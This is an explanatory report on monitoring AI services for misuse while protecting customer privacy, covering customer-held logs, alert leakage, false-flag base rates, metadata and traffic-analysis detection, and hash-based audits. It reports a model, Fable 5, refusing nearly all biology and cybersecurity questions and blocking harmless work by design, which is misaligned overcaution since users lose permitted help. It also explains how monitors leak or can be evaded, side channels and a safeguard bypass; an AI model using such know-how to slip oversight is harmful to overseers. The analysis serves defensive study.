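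The risk of the monitor leaking data depends a good deal on where it runs. If it runs inside the customer's own network, the customer can block all outgoing data except the alerts. An alert that gives only a category and a severity level can carry little information. With 50 categories and four levels, there are 200 possible alerts, so each could carry less than one byte, and a dishonest monitor would need thousands to smuggle out a page of text. If the monitor runs on the provider's machines, the customer has no such control. Anthropic mentions that customers who store their own data will pay "egress" fees, which cloud companies charge when data leaves their network. This suggests that in some versions of EFS the records travel to Anthropic's computers for analysis.

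A customer could get stronger assurance from special hardware that proves which program is running before the key is released to it. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such infrastructure, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, sealed hardware and remote proof of this kind can give better guarantees than a written policy. He also calls the field "an open area of exploration" and lists software updates and appeals among its unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a provider will want to change its classifiers quickly when attackers change their methods, while a careful customer will want to inspect each new version before trusting it with the key. The talk is evidence of what OpenAI's engineers are working on, but it does not establish that PSP already uses this hardware.

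Gogia thinks PSP is feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. That seems right for both systems. A customer can check where the records are stored and who holds the key, but it mostly has to trust the provider about what the monitor does with the text.

### A monitor entirely on the customer's premises

A customer can avoid this dependence by running the monitor itself. To do so, it needs an open-weight classifier, whose trained parameters anyone can download. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes in October 2025. The customer supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model outputs a judgment on whether the text breaks the policy, along with its reasoning. A bank could write a rule against putting merger plans into a chatbot, apply it to its own logs without giving an outsider's software access to them, and change the rule the next day without retraining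 the model.

To measure accuracy, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the human labels on every one. The larger model scored 46.3 per cent, the smaller one 43.6 per cent, and OpenAI's internal system 52.2 per cent. A model can score this low and still judge most individual policies correctly. For example, a classifier that judged each of five policies correctly 85 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all five right in only about 44 per cent of cases.

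A customer using the larger model in 2025 therefore gave up about six percentage points compared with OpenAI's own tool, a modest loss for keeping everything in-house, on a test where that tool also failed nearly half the time. The figures are more than a year old, which is a long time for this kind of model. The test also measured judgments about pieces of content, not whether a classifier could connect four innocent-looking requests over ten days. To use a classifier for that, the customer would have to assemble the history and decide what to show the model.

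Two other disadvantages would remain even if the accuracy gap closed. An attacker can download the same classifier and study it unnoticed, whereas a provider can keep its own classifiers secret and notice when someone is testing them. The provider also cannot tell whether the customer has switched the monitor on. A bank can use an on-premises classifier to police its employees, but the classifier gives OpenAI or Anthropic no assurance that the bank itself isn't misusing the service.

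### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Customer custody works well if the wrongdoer is a single employee. The bank's security team knows the employee's job, can ask a manager about it and can see evidence that no AI company has, such as door records and email. It may well reach a better judgment than a reviewer at Anthropic. But the customer has to do the work. Help Net Security told security chiefs at regulated firms that under EFS "the alert queue is now yours to staff." Customer custody also depends on someone other than that employee running the storage account.

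If the firm is dishonest, the same design sends the warning to the culprit. For example, a company might sell "security testing" as a cover for breaking into other firms' networks. When it receives a Safety Case describing a pattern of intrusion, it can ignore the case, and it learns which of its activities the monitor noticed. Because it controls the storage, it may be able to delete the conversations before anyone asks for them.

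Anthropic has some protection against a dishonest customer. Its real-time classifiers still check each exchange, it keeps their results, and it can suspend an account. But the argument for EFS was that the worst misuse shows up only across many exchanges. If only the customer receives the cross-exchange findings, Anthropic has roughly the same checks against a dishonest customer that it called insufficient when it introduced the 30-day rule.

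PSP does better here, because OpenAI learns that a serious pattern exists even if the customer says nothing. OpenAI can suspend the account based on the category and severity. But it lacks the evidence to tell a criminal from a real security tester. It can ask for the conversations, but the customer decides whether to share them. A guilty firm will refuse or send a harmless selection, and an innocent law firm may also refuse because the text is privileged. OpenAI then has to decide whether to cut off a customer that may be innocent or keep serving one that may be breaking into hospitals.

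Safety Retention lets OpenAI override this arrangement, but OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing and can store only what the customer sends afterwards. The delay would give a dishonest firm time to behave well or move to another provider. The override is therefore more useful for checking on a customer who wants to keep the service than for catching one who is ready to leave.

Both companies limit the problem by choosing who may join. A globally important bank has regulators, auditors and a great deal to lose, so it is unlikely to be a front for a criminal gang. The safety of customer custody therefore depends partly on vetting, and would weaken if the companies extended the arrangement to small firms they knew little about. Providers could also require storage that prevents anyone, including the customer, from deleting a record before a set date, which cloud companies already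 sell for financial records. This would preserve the evidence, but the provider would still need the customer's consent or a court order to see it.

### When a thief uses the customer's credentials

Customer custody works much better for detecting credential theft, because the customer is a victim and wants to know. Anthropic designed EFS to look for signs of stolen or leaked credentials, and the customer can often confirm a theft in minutes. If requests about remote-access tools start arriving under the key for a bank's billing program, the bank's engineers will know the program has no reason to send them. They can cancel the key without telling Anthropic anything about the bank's business.

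The speed of the response depends on the customer. A large bank has staff watching alerts around the clock, but a smaller company may not read a weekend Safety Case until Monday, which gives the thief more time to use the account. Under PSP, OpenAI also gets the signal and could suspend the account sooner. However, it would act on less information, and a suspension could stop legitimate work on the same account.

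Keeping the records in the company's own cloud account puts them within reach of an intruder the monitor is supposed to find, unless the company separates that account from its other systems. An intruder who has broken into the account may be able to read the alerts about himself, delete the evidence and copy weeks of the company's prompts. A thief who has only an API key cannot reach the stored records.

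### When the misuse spans several customers

Suppose an attacker has stolen keys from three companies. He uses the first to research a target, the second to write malicious code and the third to sort the stolen files. Each company's archive contains only one part of the operation, so a monitor that searches the archives separately may find nothing alarming.

Anthropic justified EFS by the need to connect activity "across time and accounts", and OpenAI also mentioned coordination across accounts. Both may mean only the accounts within a single customer, since one company can have thousands. Neither company explained in its announcement whether the monitor can compare one customer's records with another's. Customers would object to such comparisons, because they took custody of their records partly to keep them separate from other customers' records.

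OpenAI's signals are a partial remedy because they arrive in one place, but a category and a severity are too coarse to link cases. If 1,000 customers each produced one alert a week for "computer intrusion", mostly because of legitimate testing, the attacker's three alerts would not stand out. To connect them, OpenAI would need more specific details, such as the name of the target or the address of a server the attacker controls. These details come from the content, and a customer might reasonably refuse to send them.

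Splitting the monitoring between companies makes this harder still. When Amazon runs the monitor for Claude on Bedrock and Google runs it on Google's cloud, an attacker who uses stolen keys on both faces two separate monitors, and Anthropic may not see the output of either. Under the original 30-day rule, Anthropic could at least compare conversations across all the customers whose records it held. That comparison becomes less complete each time a customer moves its records into its own account, unless the provider keeps some smaller trace of what the records contain.

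## Flags: what an alert reveals and how often it is wrong

Customer custody keeps conversations away from the AI company, but the company may still receive alerts about them. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI sees the category and severity of each alert, and Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even for customers with zero data retention. An entry such as "account 4471, biological weapons, high severity" contains nothing the user wrote, but it could end a scientist's career if it leaked. The entry is also probably wrong if the classifier was looking for something rare.

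### What an alert reveals without any text

A flag that is wrong about a user's intent can still reveal what the user is working on. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. If a drug company's legitimate work sets off a series of toxicology flags, anyone who sees them learns something about its research. Flags on the work of a law firm defending a man accused of possessing child abuse images might likewise reveal what kind of case it has taken on.

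The wording of the category matters too. A classifier that flags most advanced biology could label its output "biology content" or "possible biological weapons". Both labels rest on the same evidence, but the second is an accusation against the user.

The user may not have written the text that caused the flag. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A colleague's document could therefore cause a flag on the account of the person who opened it.

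Anthropic launched Fable 5 with some safeguards that were invisible to users, because attackers can probe visible ones. Within days it apologised and made them visible, in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. The API now returns a reason when a request is refused, so the category also reaches the customer's software and any logs it keeps. Users can contest a flag only if they know about it, but knowing also helps attackers test different wordings.

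### Counting what leaks

Information theory measures leakage in bits. An output with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes/no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among 32 labels carries at most five.

Real classifiers often return more than that. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation tool that returns an overall yes/no flag, a yes/no flag and a score for each category and, where relevant, whether text or an image was responsible. With twelve categories, the category flags alone could carry up to 12 bits, and twelve scores to three decimal places could carry about 120 bits. The true figure for the scores would be lower because related categories tend to move together, but a full set of scores might still be enough to identify a particular text.

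These maximums limit how much information a dishonest monitor can smuggle out, but they don't measure harm. Leaking even one bit, such as the result of an HIV test, can hurt someone. The maximums also don't show how unevenly the leakage is spread across accounts. If a monitor flags one account in 1,000, its output reveals about 0.01 bits per account on average. But a flag reveals about ten bits about the flagged person, because it places them in a group a thousand times smaller than the whole.

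Answers that each reveal little can also identify someone when combined. If each yes/no answer halves the number of candidates, 33 answers are enough to single out one person among eight billion, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. In a company with 10,000 employees, 14 are enough.

The same method can extract the contents of a document. Suppose a monitor may answer each question about a bank's draft merger agreement with only one bit, yes or no. The monitor's operator wants to know the price per share, which is between one cent and $1,000. He asks whether it is above $500, then whether it is above $250 or $750, depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. After 17 questions he has the price to the cent, because 2¹⁷ is more than the 100,000 possible prices.

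Limiting the size of each answer therefore protects little unless the number of questions is also limited. That second limit must cover each customer or document as a whole, since a monitor that returns one bit a day about an account can return 365 bits in a year. The stable user identifiers that OpenAI recommends make it easier to combine the answers.

### Why most flags for rare misuse are wrong

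Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier flags 95 per cent of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. That produces 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, even though the classifier is right about 99.9 per cent of all conversations.

The table varies the number of malicious conversations and the false-positive rate, the share of innocent conversations the classifier flags. The classifier still catches 95 per cent of the malicious ones.

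| Malicious conversations in 10 million | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags (approx.) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,500 | 10,000 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

Catching more of the malicious conversations barely makes flags more reliable, because even a classifier that missed none would add only five correct flags to the original example. To make flags much more reliable, a provider has to reduce false alarms or apply the classifier where misuse is more common.

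In the check of its contractors' old traffic described earlier, where misuse was very rare or absent, Anthropic found no concerning misuse in any of the 62 flagged transcripts. If a group contains no attackers, every flag is false, however good the classifier is.

A second check can remove most of the false flags. Suppose another classifier examines only the 10,095 flagged conversations, and upholds 90 per cent of the correct flags and 1 per cent of the false ones. About 86 correct flags and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are correct. But the system now misses about 14 malicious conversations instead of five.

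That calculation assumes the second classifier rarely repeats the first one's mistakes. Two classifiers trained on similar examples may both mistake the same vaccine protocol for a weapon. If the second upheld 10 per cent of the false flags, about 1,000 would remain, and only 8 per cent of all the flags it upheld would be right.

Developers can try to make the two checks fail in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines a classifier that reads the text with a "probe", a calculation on the main model's internal activity that takes little compute. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and the combination stopped more attacks than either part alone. These results concern missed attacks and may not apply to false alarms. On its own, the probe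 flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

Counting flags per account can also filter out mistakes. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report published in July 2026, OpenAI suggests that someone trying to build a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. A novelist who sets off one flag would look different from an attacker who sets off thirty. But a virologist might also set off thirty, so counting flags filters out chance errors but not those caused by a user's profession.

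### Published error rates

The published figures for deployed classifiers are hard to compare because developers count different things. Cunningham and colleagues give the clearest figure for live traffic. Throughout December 2025, they ran their system in the background on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, checking only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier version.

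The 0.05 per cent includes correct flags, so the false-positive rate was at most about that. Flagging 0.05 per cent of 10 million queries would produce about 5,000 flags. Even at this rate, a user who sent 1,000 queries would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one flag if flags fell at random.

In practice, false flags fall mostly on specialists. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, ran the earlier system on harmless chemistry questions. It wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of those from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26 per cent of those from GPQA, a graduate-level test. They attributed the difference mainly to the classifier's limited ability to interpret advanced chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. A low average error rate across all users can therefore hide a high one for chemists.

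Fable 5 shows the same concentration on a larger scale. Anthropic's early data showed flags in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The rate per message would look lower. If every session had 20 messages and each flagged session had only one flagged message, 5 per cent of sessions would be 0.25 per cent of messages. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reported that the testing company Vals AI found Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable also refused about 35 per cent of the long tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam.

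Anthropic intended many of these false flags. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company widened this margin for Fable 5. It also trained a new classifier after researchers at Amazon reported a way round the cybersecurity safeguards. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

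In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and reported about 85 per cent fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model in its own tests. That figure covers both correct and mistaken switches, so it does not show how many of the remaining ones were mistakes. In September, Anthropic said its false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and requests about developing advanced AI models. It gave no rates and did not list cybersecurity. Anthropic charges for requests that these three classifiers block before the model has answered, so a user can be charged for a request flagged by mistake. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

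OpenAI has published more about test design. Its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web, describes a two-stage monitor. The first stage checks whether a prompt or response concerns biology. On synthetically labelled examples resembling live traffic, it caught 96 per cent of biology content, and 74 per cent of what it flagged was biology. The second stage looks for dangerous help. It caught 84 per cent of dangerous examples, and 65 per cent of its flags were correct.

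The 65 per cent comes from OpenAI's test of the second stage on a deliberately difficult set, labelled by biology experts, that included borderline cases and jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. Dangerous examples were probably far more common in that set than in real traffic, so the figure does not mean that two in three flags would be right in ordinary use. With the same classifier, the share of correct flags would fall as dangerous requests became rarer, as in the table above, although real traffic would also contain many easier cases.

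Other published results give the share of dangerous prompts caught, but not how many harmless users the monitor would flag. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reported that a monitor for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models blocked 98.7 per cent of risky prompts in a simulation. The simulation did not test users who reworded a blocked prompt and tried again. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported an early figure of 93.5 per cent on prompts from testers attempting tasks related to new biological threats.

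Anthropic overturned about 0.4 per cent of its account bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, which gives a rough error rate per account. The true share of mistaken bans could be much higher, since most banned users did not appeal, and it could be very different for serious kinds of misuse.

None of these figures measures the share of flags in live traffic that were correct, which is what a flagged user would most want to know. A provider could estimate it by reviewing a random sample of flags, but people would have to read the sampled conversations.

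### Who should check a doubtful flag?

How many false flags are acceptable depends on what the provider does in response to a flag. Fable users who trigger one usually get an answer from a weaker model, and nobody has to read their conversation. This is annoying but tolerable, so Anthropic can reasonably set a wide safety margin. The same flags would be poor grounds for banning someone and worse grounds for calling the police. A provider that uses one classifier for both purposes should at least require a higher score before acting against a person.

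A higher score often won't show whether a user is innocent, because the text of the request would be the same either way. In its post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists activities, such as developing exploits and moving through a network, that are part of both real attacks and ordinary security testing. It says the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The evidence that would correct a false flag is often the most confidential material the user has. A security tester could prove authorisation with a contract, but the contract names the client and the systems the client is worried about. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the research plan that would clear them may be a trade secret.

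The choice of reviewer determines who sees it. The numbers below come from the example with 95 correct flags and 10,000 false ones.

| Who checks the flag | Errors | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Action against about 10,000 innocent conversations | No person reads anything |
| A second classifier | About 100 to 1,000 false flags remain; the system misses more real misuse | No person reads anything, but the remaining flags are still sensitive |
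| The customer's staff | They know the user's job and permissions, but may be protecting a colleague or the firm | The employer reads the employee's conversations |
| The provider's staff | They can recognise methods from other cases, but may not know what the user is authorised to do | Outsiders read about 10,000 innocent conversations to find 95 malicious ones |

Combining these options works better than any one of them. If software removes most of the false flags first, the number of conversations people have to read falls from 10,095 to about 186 in the favourable case. At ten minutes each, the work falls from nearly 1,700 hours to 31, and strangers read about 100 innocent conversations instead of 10,000. These figures rise if reviewers also read the surrounding conversations, as they often must. A business customer's own staff are usually the best people to read the remaining conversations,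 unless the business itself is under suspicion.

Expert reviewers make fewer mistakes but can increase the harm from exposing users' data. OpenAI used biothreat experts alongside its automated systems to decide which users of ChatGPT agent to ban. An expert is more likely to recognise a legitimate vaccine project and to understand what makes it valuable, so a drug company might prefer a reviewer who could not follow its work.

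Vetting users in advance avoids some of these reviews. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards, and OpenAI announced a similar scheme alongside ChatGPT agent. Applicants explain once who they are and what they do, instead of having a stranger read their conversations each time a classifier flags them. This reduces false flags among the specialists who receive most of them. But it also gives the provider a list of people doing sensitive research and makes their accounts more valuable to a thief.

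## Metadata and commitments: monitoring without reading content

The flags discussed so far come from software that has read the conversation. A monitor can instead use metadata, such as which account sent a request, when it was sent, how long it was and who paid for it. Metadata reveals some kinds of misuse but not others, and it can be sensitive too. Another technique, the cryptographic commitment, lets an auditor check a provider's records without receiving copies of them.

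### What metadata shows

| Metadata | Possible misuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | Someone opens accounts in bulk | A company enrols its staff |
| Request rate | A thief uses a stolen key, or a program harvests answers | A batch job or software test |
| Message length | Someone floods the model with text to weaken its safeguards | A long contract |
| Retries | Someone keeps rewording a refused request | A faulty connection |
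| Payment details | One person runs many accounts | An office shares a card |
| Timing | A key is active while its owner sleeps | A scheduled job, or colleagues abroad |

Each signal is weak, but several together can be convincing. Forty accounts that are each a day old, share a payment card, and send messages of the same length a few seconds apart probably belong to one operation. If a billing program has sent 200 short requests every night for a year and then sends 5,000 long ones at noon, its owner should probably cancel the API key.

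Metadata might also help detect the attacker who uses keys stolen from three companies. The provider handles all three streams and may see the same network address behind them. It can also compare the software making the connections. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes fingerprints that identify the software library that opened an encrypted connection. If the same library appears under three unrelated keys, that is a useful lead when the library is rare, but thousands of customers may use a common library.

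Security companies already publish rules of this kind. One from Security Arsenal (2026) flags an abnormal volume of requests from a single source within an hour as a possible sign of distillation, and lists legitimate batch processing and model testing as known causes of false alarms. A Splunk rule flags a series of long-running requests as a possible jailbreak attempt, but a long document or an overloaded computer can also trigger it.

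Detecting even automated abuse sometimes requires reading the prompts. *LPDetective* (2025) detects bots that exploit chatbots by looking for prompts built from the same template. A bot that spaces out its requests might send a normal number of them but still repeat its wording.

Metadata is almost useless against a careful expert who asks a few questions. A chemist with a two-year-old account, paid for with her own card, might ask five questions about nerve agents over a month. A student revising for a toxicology exam could produce the same metadata. Metadata monitoring is therefore weakest against some of the most dangerous misuse, where one capable person needs only a little help.

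### An experiment that deletes the text

One experiment appears to show that a detector works almost as well when it ignores the words of a conversation. Two Chinese technology publications summarise it, Data Party THU in *Can LLM Attack Detection Work Without Storing Any Conversation Text?* and DeepHub IMBA in *Can Prompt Injection Be Detected Without Storing Conversation Logs?* The system reads each turn once, calculates numerical features and deletes the text. Of its 28 features, 17 depend on the words, including one that measures how closely a message resembles a jailbreak. The other 11 describe behaviour, including retries, the growth of messages and the structure of the session.

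The experimenters used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to generate conversations in eight scenarios. Five were attacks: role-play jailbreaks, prompt injection (planting instructions in material the model reads), filling the model's context with text, retrying after refusals, and abnormal chains of tool use. The three harmless scenarios were ordinary questions, normal tool use and long chats.

The detector had an F1 score of 0.982 with all 28 features and 0.968 with only the 11 text-independent ones. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The widely repeated figure of about 98.5 per cent of performance retained is the lower score divided by the higher. Data Party THU also describes this figure as the share of attacks detected, but a ratio of two F1 scores does not measure that.

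The test favours behavioural features, because three of the five attacks consist largely of unusual behaviour. Jailbreaks were harder to detect, and the system at first caught only about 75 per cent of them because averaging its signals over a whole session diluted attacks that came late. The experimenters improved detection by keeping the session's highest jailbreak score, but that score comes from the text, so a system that cannot read the text cannot use it. The summaries are also inconsistent about which features one test configuration used.

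Both summaries report that false alarms fell after the experimenters changed the detection method and enlarged the dataset, but neither gives the rate. If the eight scenarios were equally common, and the share of the text-blind detector's alarms that were correct equalled the share of attacks it caught, it would flag roughly 5 per cent of harmless conversations. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations with 100 malicious ones, it would produce more than 500,000 false flags and 97 correct ones.

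*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reported a much weaker result for AI agents. Using metadata alone, its detector ranked a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless session 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tasks and measures differ. Together they suggest that metadata works when an attack changes the pattern of activity in a session but fails when the harm is in the text.

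A provider could also monitor signals from the processors that run the model. *RouteScan* (2026) audits safety using records of which internal parts of a model handle a prompt. It tested privacy by having an attacker try to reconstruct medical prompts from these signals. The reconstructions shared few words with the originals, and a model checking 54 of them found no sensitive fact reproduced exactly. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one method of reconstruction, and signals that reveal whether a prompt is dangerous must also carry some information about its subject.

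### Whisper Leak: inferring topics from encrypted traffic

Metadata about a bank's AI use could reveal a secret deal if it showed the mergers team suddenly working through the weekend. Someone who sees only encrypted traffic may learn still more. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed how an observer, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can infer the topic of a conversation from that traffic.

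Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text in each piece but not its size, since an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. An observer of the traffic sees a sequence of sizes and pauses. Answers on the same topic tend to produce similar sequences, which a classifier can learn to recognise.

The researchers tested 28 models. They asked each one 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, and mixed in about 11,700 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic and held back 20 versions of the question for testing. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 97 per cent on a measure that combines catching the target topic with avoiding false alarms.

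Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) then projected the results to traffic with one conversation about money laundering for every 10,000 about something else. For 17 models, the classifier could find at least a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. For eight, it could find half. The paper warned that a government could use the method to identify people discussing protests or banned material.

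The projection of no false alarms is less certain than it sounds. For four models, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 100 to 10.5 per cent when the classifier had to find half the target conversations. A single false alarm among roughly 2,300 unrelated test questions would produce that drop. If the true false-alarm rate were 1 in 1,000, a test of that size would still show none about one time in ten, but real traffic would produce ten false alarms for every conversation about money laundering. The researchers advise a conservative reading. However, someone who watched the same person for weeks could combine many observations.

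OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of an answer to hide the piece's size. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, this reduced the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. Microsoft considers the remaining risk impractical to exploit. Sending several words at a time also helps with most models, and adding fake messages helps somewhat but can double or triple the traffic.

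Later work suggests that the problem persists. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) recovered on average about 70 per cent of the information in medical and legal conversations despite such defences. *SkillWatermark* (2026), by contrast, points out that padding and batching defeated an older attack that reconstructed wording, and that topic classifiers depend on being trained on similar prompts.

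Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, identified which of six kinds of request a user had made with 76.7 per cent accuracy, against about 17 per cent for guessing. But they ran the models themselves and used only ten prompts of each kind, and their observer knew that every request belonged to one of the six. Ordinary users' requests are much more varied.

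A company could use the same methods to look for misuse on its own network without decrypting anything. *Detecting Shadow AI* objects that inferring topics this way comes "uncomfortably close to the content that a governance tool should not look at". The objection seems right. If a monitor can work out from packet sizes that an employee is asking about cancer treatment, hiding the exact question does little to protect the employee's privacy.

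### Records kept by cloud hosts

A cloud company can record who rents its processors, how many they use and for how long, without looking at what those customers run. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

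Training a large model requires its processors to exchange far more data than running one does, so a host could limit the connections between them to permit running models but not training them. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reports experiments supporting this distinction and mentions a 2026 prototype by another group. But neither customer records nor connection limits show whether someone is using a model for fraud, because a fraudster and an honest call centre may rent identical machines.

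### Committing to records without handing them over

Cryptographic commitments can give an outside auditor more information. They rely on hashing, the one-way scrambling described earlier. Changing one letter in a record changes its hash completely, and finding two records with the same hash is practically impossible. An audit could work like this:

1. The provider adds a random number to each record, to defeat guessing, and hashes the two together.
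2. The provider sends the hashes to the auditor but keeps the records and random numbers.
3. The auditor then chooses some of the hashes at random.
4. The provider puts the matching records into a secure environment, such as an isolated room of computers or a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed region of a processor.
5. Software there hashes the records again. A mismatch shows that the provider has supplied something different from what it originally hashed.
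6. The software checks the records against agreed rules and releases only the result.

The provider cannot alter its records without risking detection once it learns which ones the auditor wants. The auditor never receives any conversations, but software in the secure environment reads the sampled ones.

### How large the sample must be

Suppose a fraction *f* of the records break a rule. A randomly chosen record is clean with probability 1 − *f*, so all *n* records in a sample are clean with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

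| Share of records that break the rule | Chance with 100 records | Chance with 1,000 | Chance with 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Almost certain | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% | About 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | About 300,000 |

These figures assume that the software recognises every violation it sees. If it recognises only half, the auditor needs about twice as many records.

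The last row matches the example of 100 malicious conversations among 10 million. An auditor would have to sample about 300,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and would typically find only three. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations would produce about 300 false flags in that sample. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch individual users.

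Random sampling of records is much better for checking the provider's own conduct. Anthropic ran some contractor exchanges without its biology classifiers. If these made up even 0.1 per cent of its traffic, a random sample of 3,000 records would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The auditor would only have needed to see that the classifier's result was missing, not what the contractor had written.

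Repeating checks also raises the chance of discovery. If 0.1 per cent of records break a rule, sampling 100 a day gives a 10 per cent chance of finding a violation on any one day and about a 95 per cent chance over a month. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that such checks can deter a cheat who needs to stay hidden, provided the cheat can expect to lose more by getting caught than they would gain.

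### Missing records and network taps

Hashes cannot prove that the provider included every record. A dishonest provider could hash a million harmless records and leave out the thousand that would incriminate it. Every record the auditor opened would match its hash, but the formula above would not apply, because the auditor would be sampling from a set that excluded the violations.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the hashes with network taps, which copy the traffic passing through a cable. Taps on every cable connecting a group of AI computers to the outside world would hash everything that went in or out and send the auditor only the hashes. The operator could still refuse to produce a record, but the auditor would know it was missing.

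The operator also needs to know that the taps are not leaking its secrets. In Cankaya's design, a simple glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything a tap sends, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and check that the tap has sent nothing else. The operator's equipment then retransmits the signal, removing any message hidden in its timing or in the light itself. Another splitter lets the auditor's device check that the operator has not altered the hashes.

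Cankaya's design is intended for agreements between rival states, such as the United States and China, which would not trust each other's chips. When an inspector challenges some hashes, the operator sends the matching traffic to an isolated facility inside its own data centre. At least three separately sourced computer systems examine it: one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. They rerun the model to check that it produced the recorded answer, and screen the text for forbidden uses. A result leaves the facility only if the systems agree. If they find no violation, the inspector may learn only which hashes passed.

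The inspector's system could still leak one bit of information by disagreeing on purpose, so both sides must agree in advance how many faults to tolerate. A mismatch may also come from a hardware error instead of cheating, so they would need a procedure for telling the two apart.

The operator might also try to send results out in ways the taps miss, or hide them in ordinary-looking answers. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections, with materials estimated to cost less than 1 per cent as much as the computers they guard. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes testing how well a permitted computation predicts each answer. The better the prediction, the less room there is for a hidden message. Neither method helps with a data centre the inspector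 does not know about.

The full system is still a proposal. Cankaya calls the design a working draft and lists parts that nobody has yet built or tested against determined attackers, including a hardwired device for removing hidden signals from network traffic.

Commitments also conflict with zero data retention. The operator must keep each record, or be able to reproduce it exactly, until the auditor can no longer ask for it. An auditor could shorten this period by choosing a sample every hour and letting the operator delete the rest. But inspectors could then no longer search the deleted traffic again with better software, and Cankaya counts such searches among the main advantages of keeping the records.

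## Aggregates: reporting patterns without reporting people

A provider can also study its traffic in bulk and report only patterns, such as the share of conversations about tax or a sudden rise in requests for fake reviews. People who read such a report never see a conversation or learn who wrote it. These aggregates have revealed new forms of abuse, but if an aggregate protects every individual, no one can use it to identify a single offender.

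### How Clio works

Much of the later work builds on Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it processes a large sample of conversations:

1. Extracting attributes. A small language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Ordinary software records simpler attributes, such as the number of turns.
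2. Grouping. Another model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then gathers neighbouring answers into groups, or clusters.
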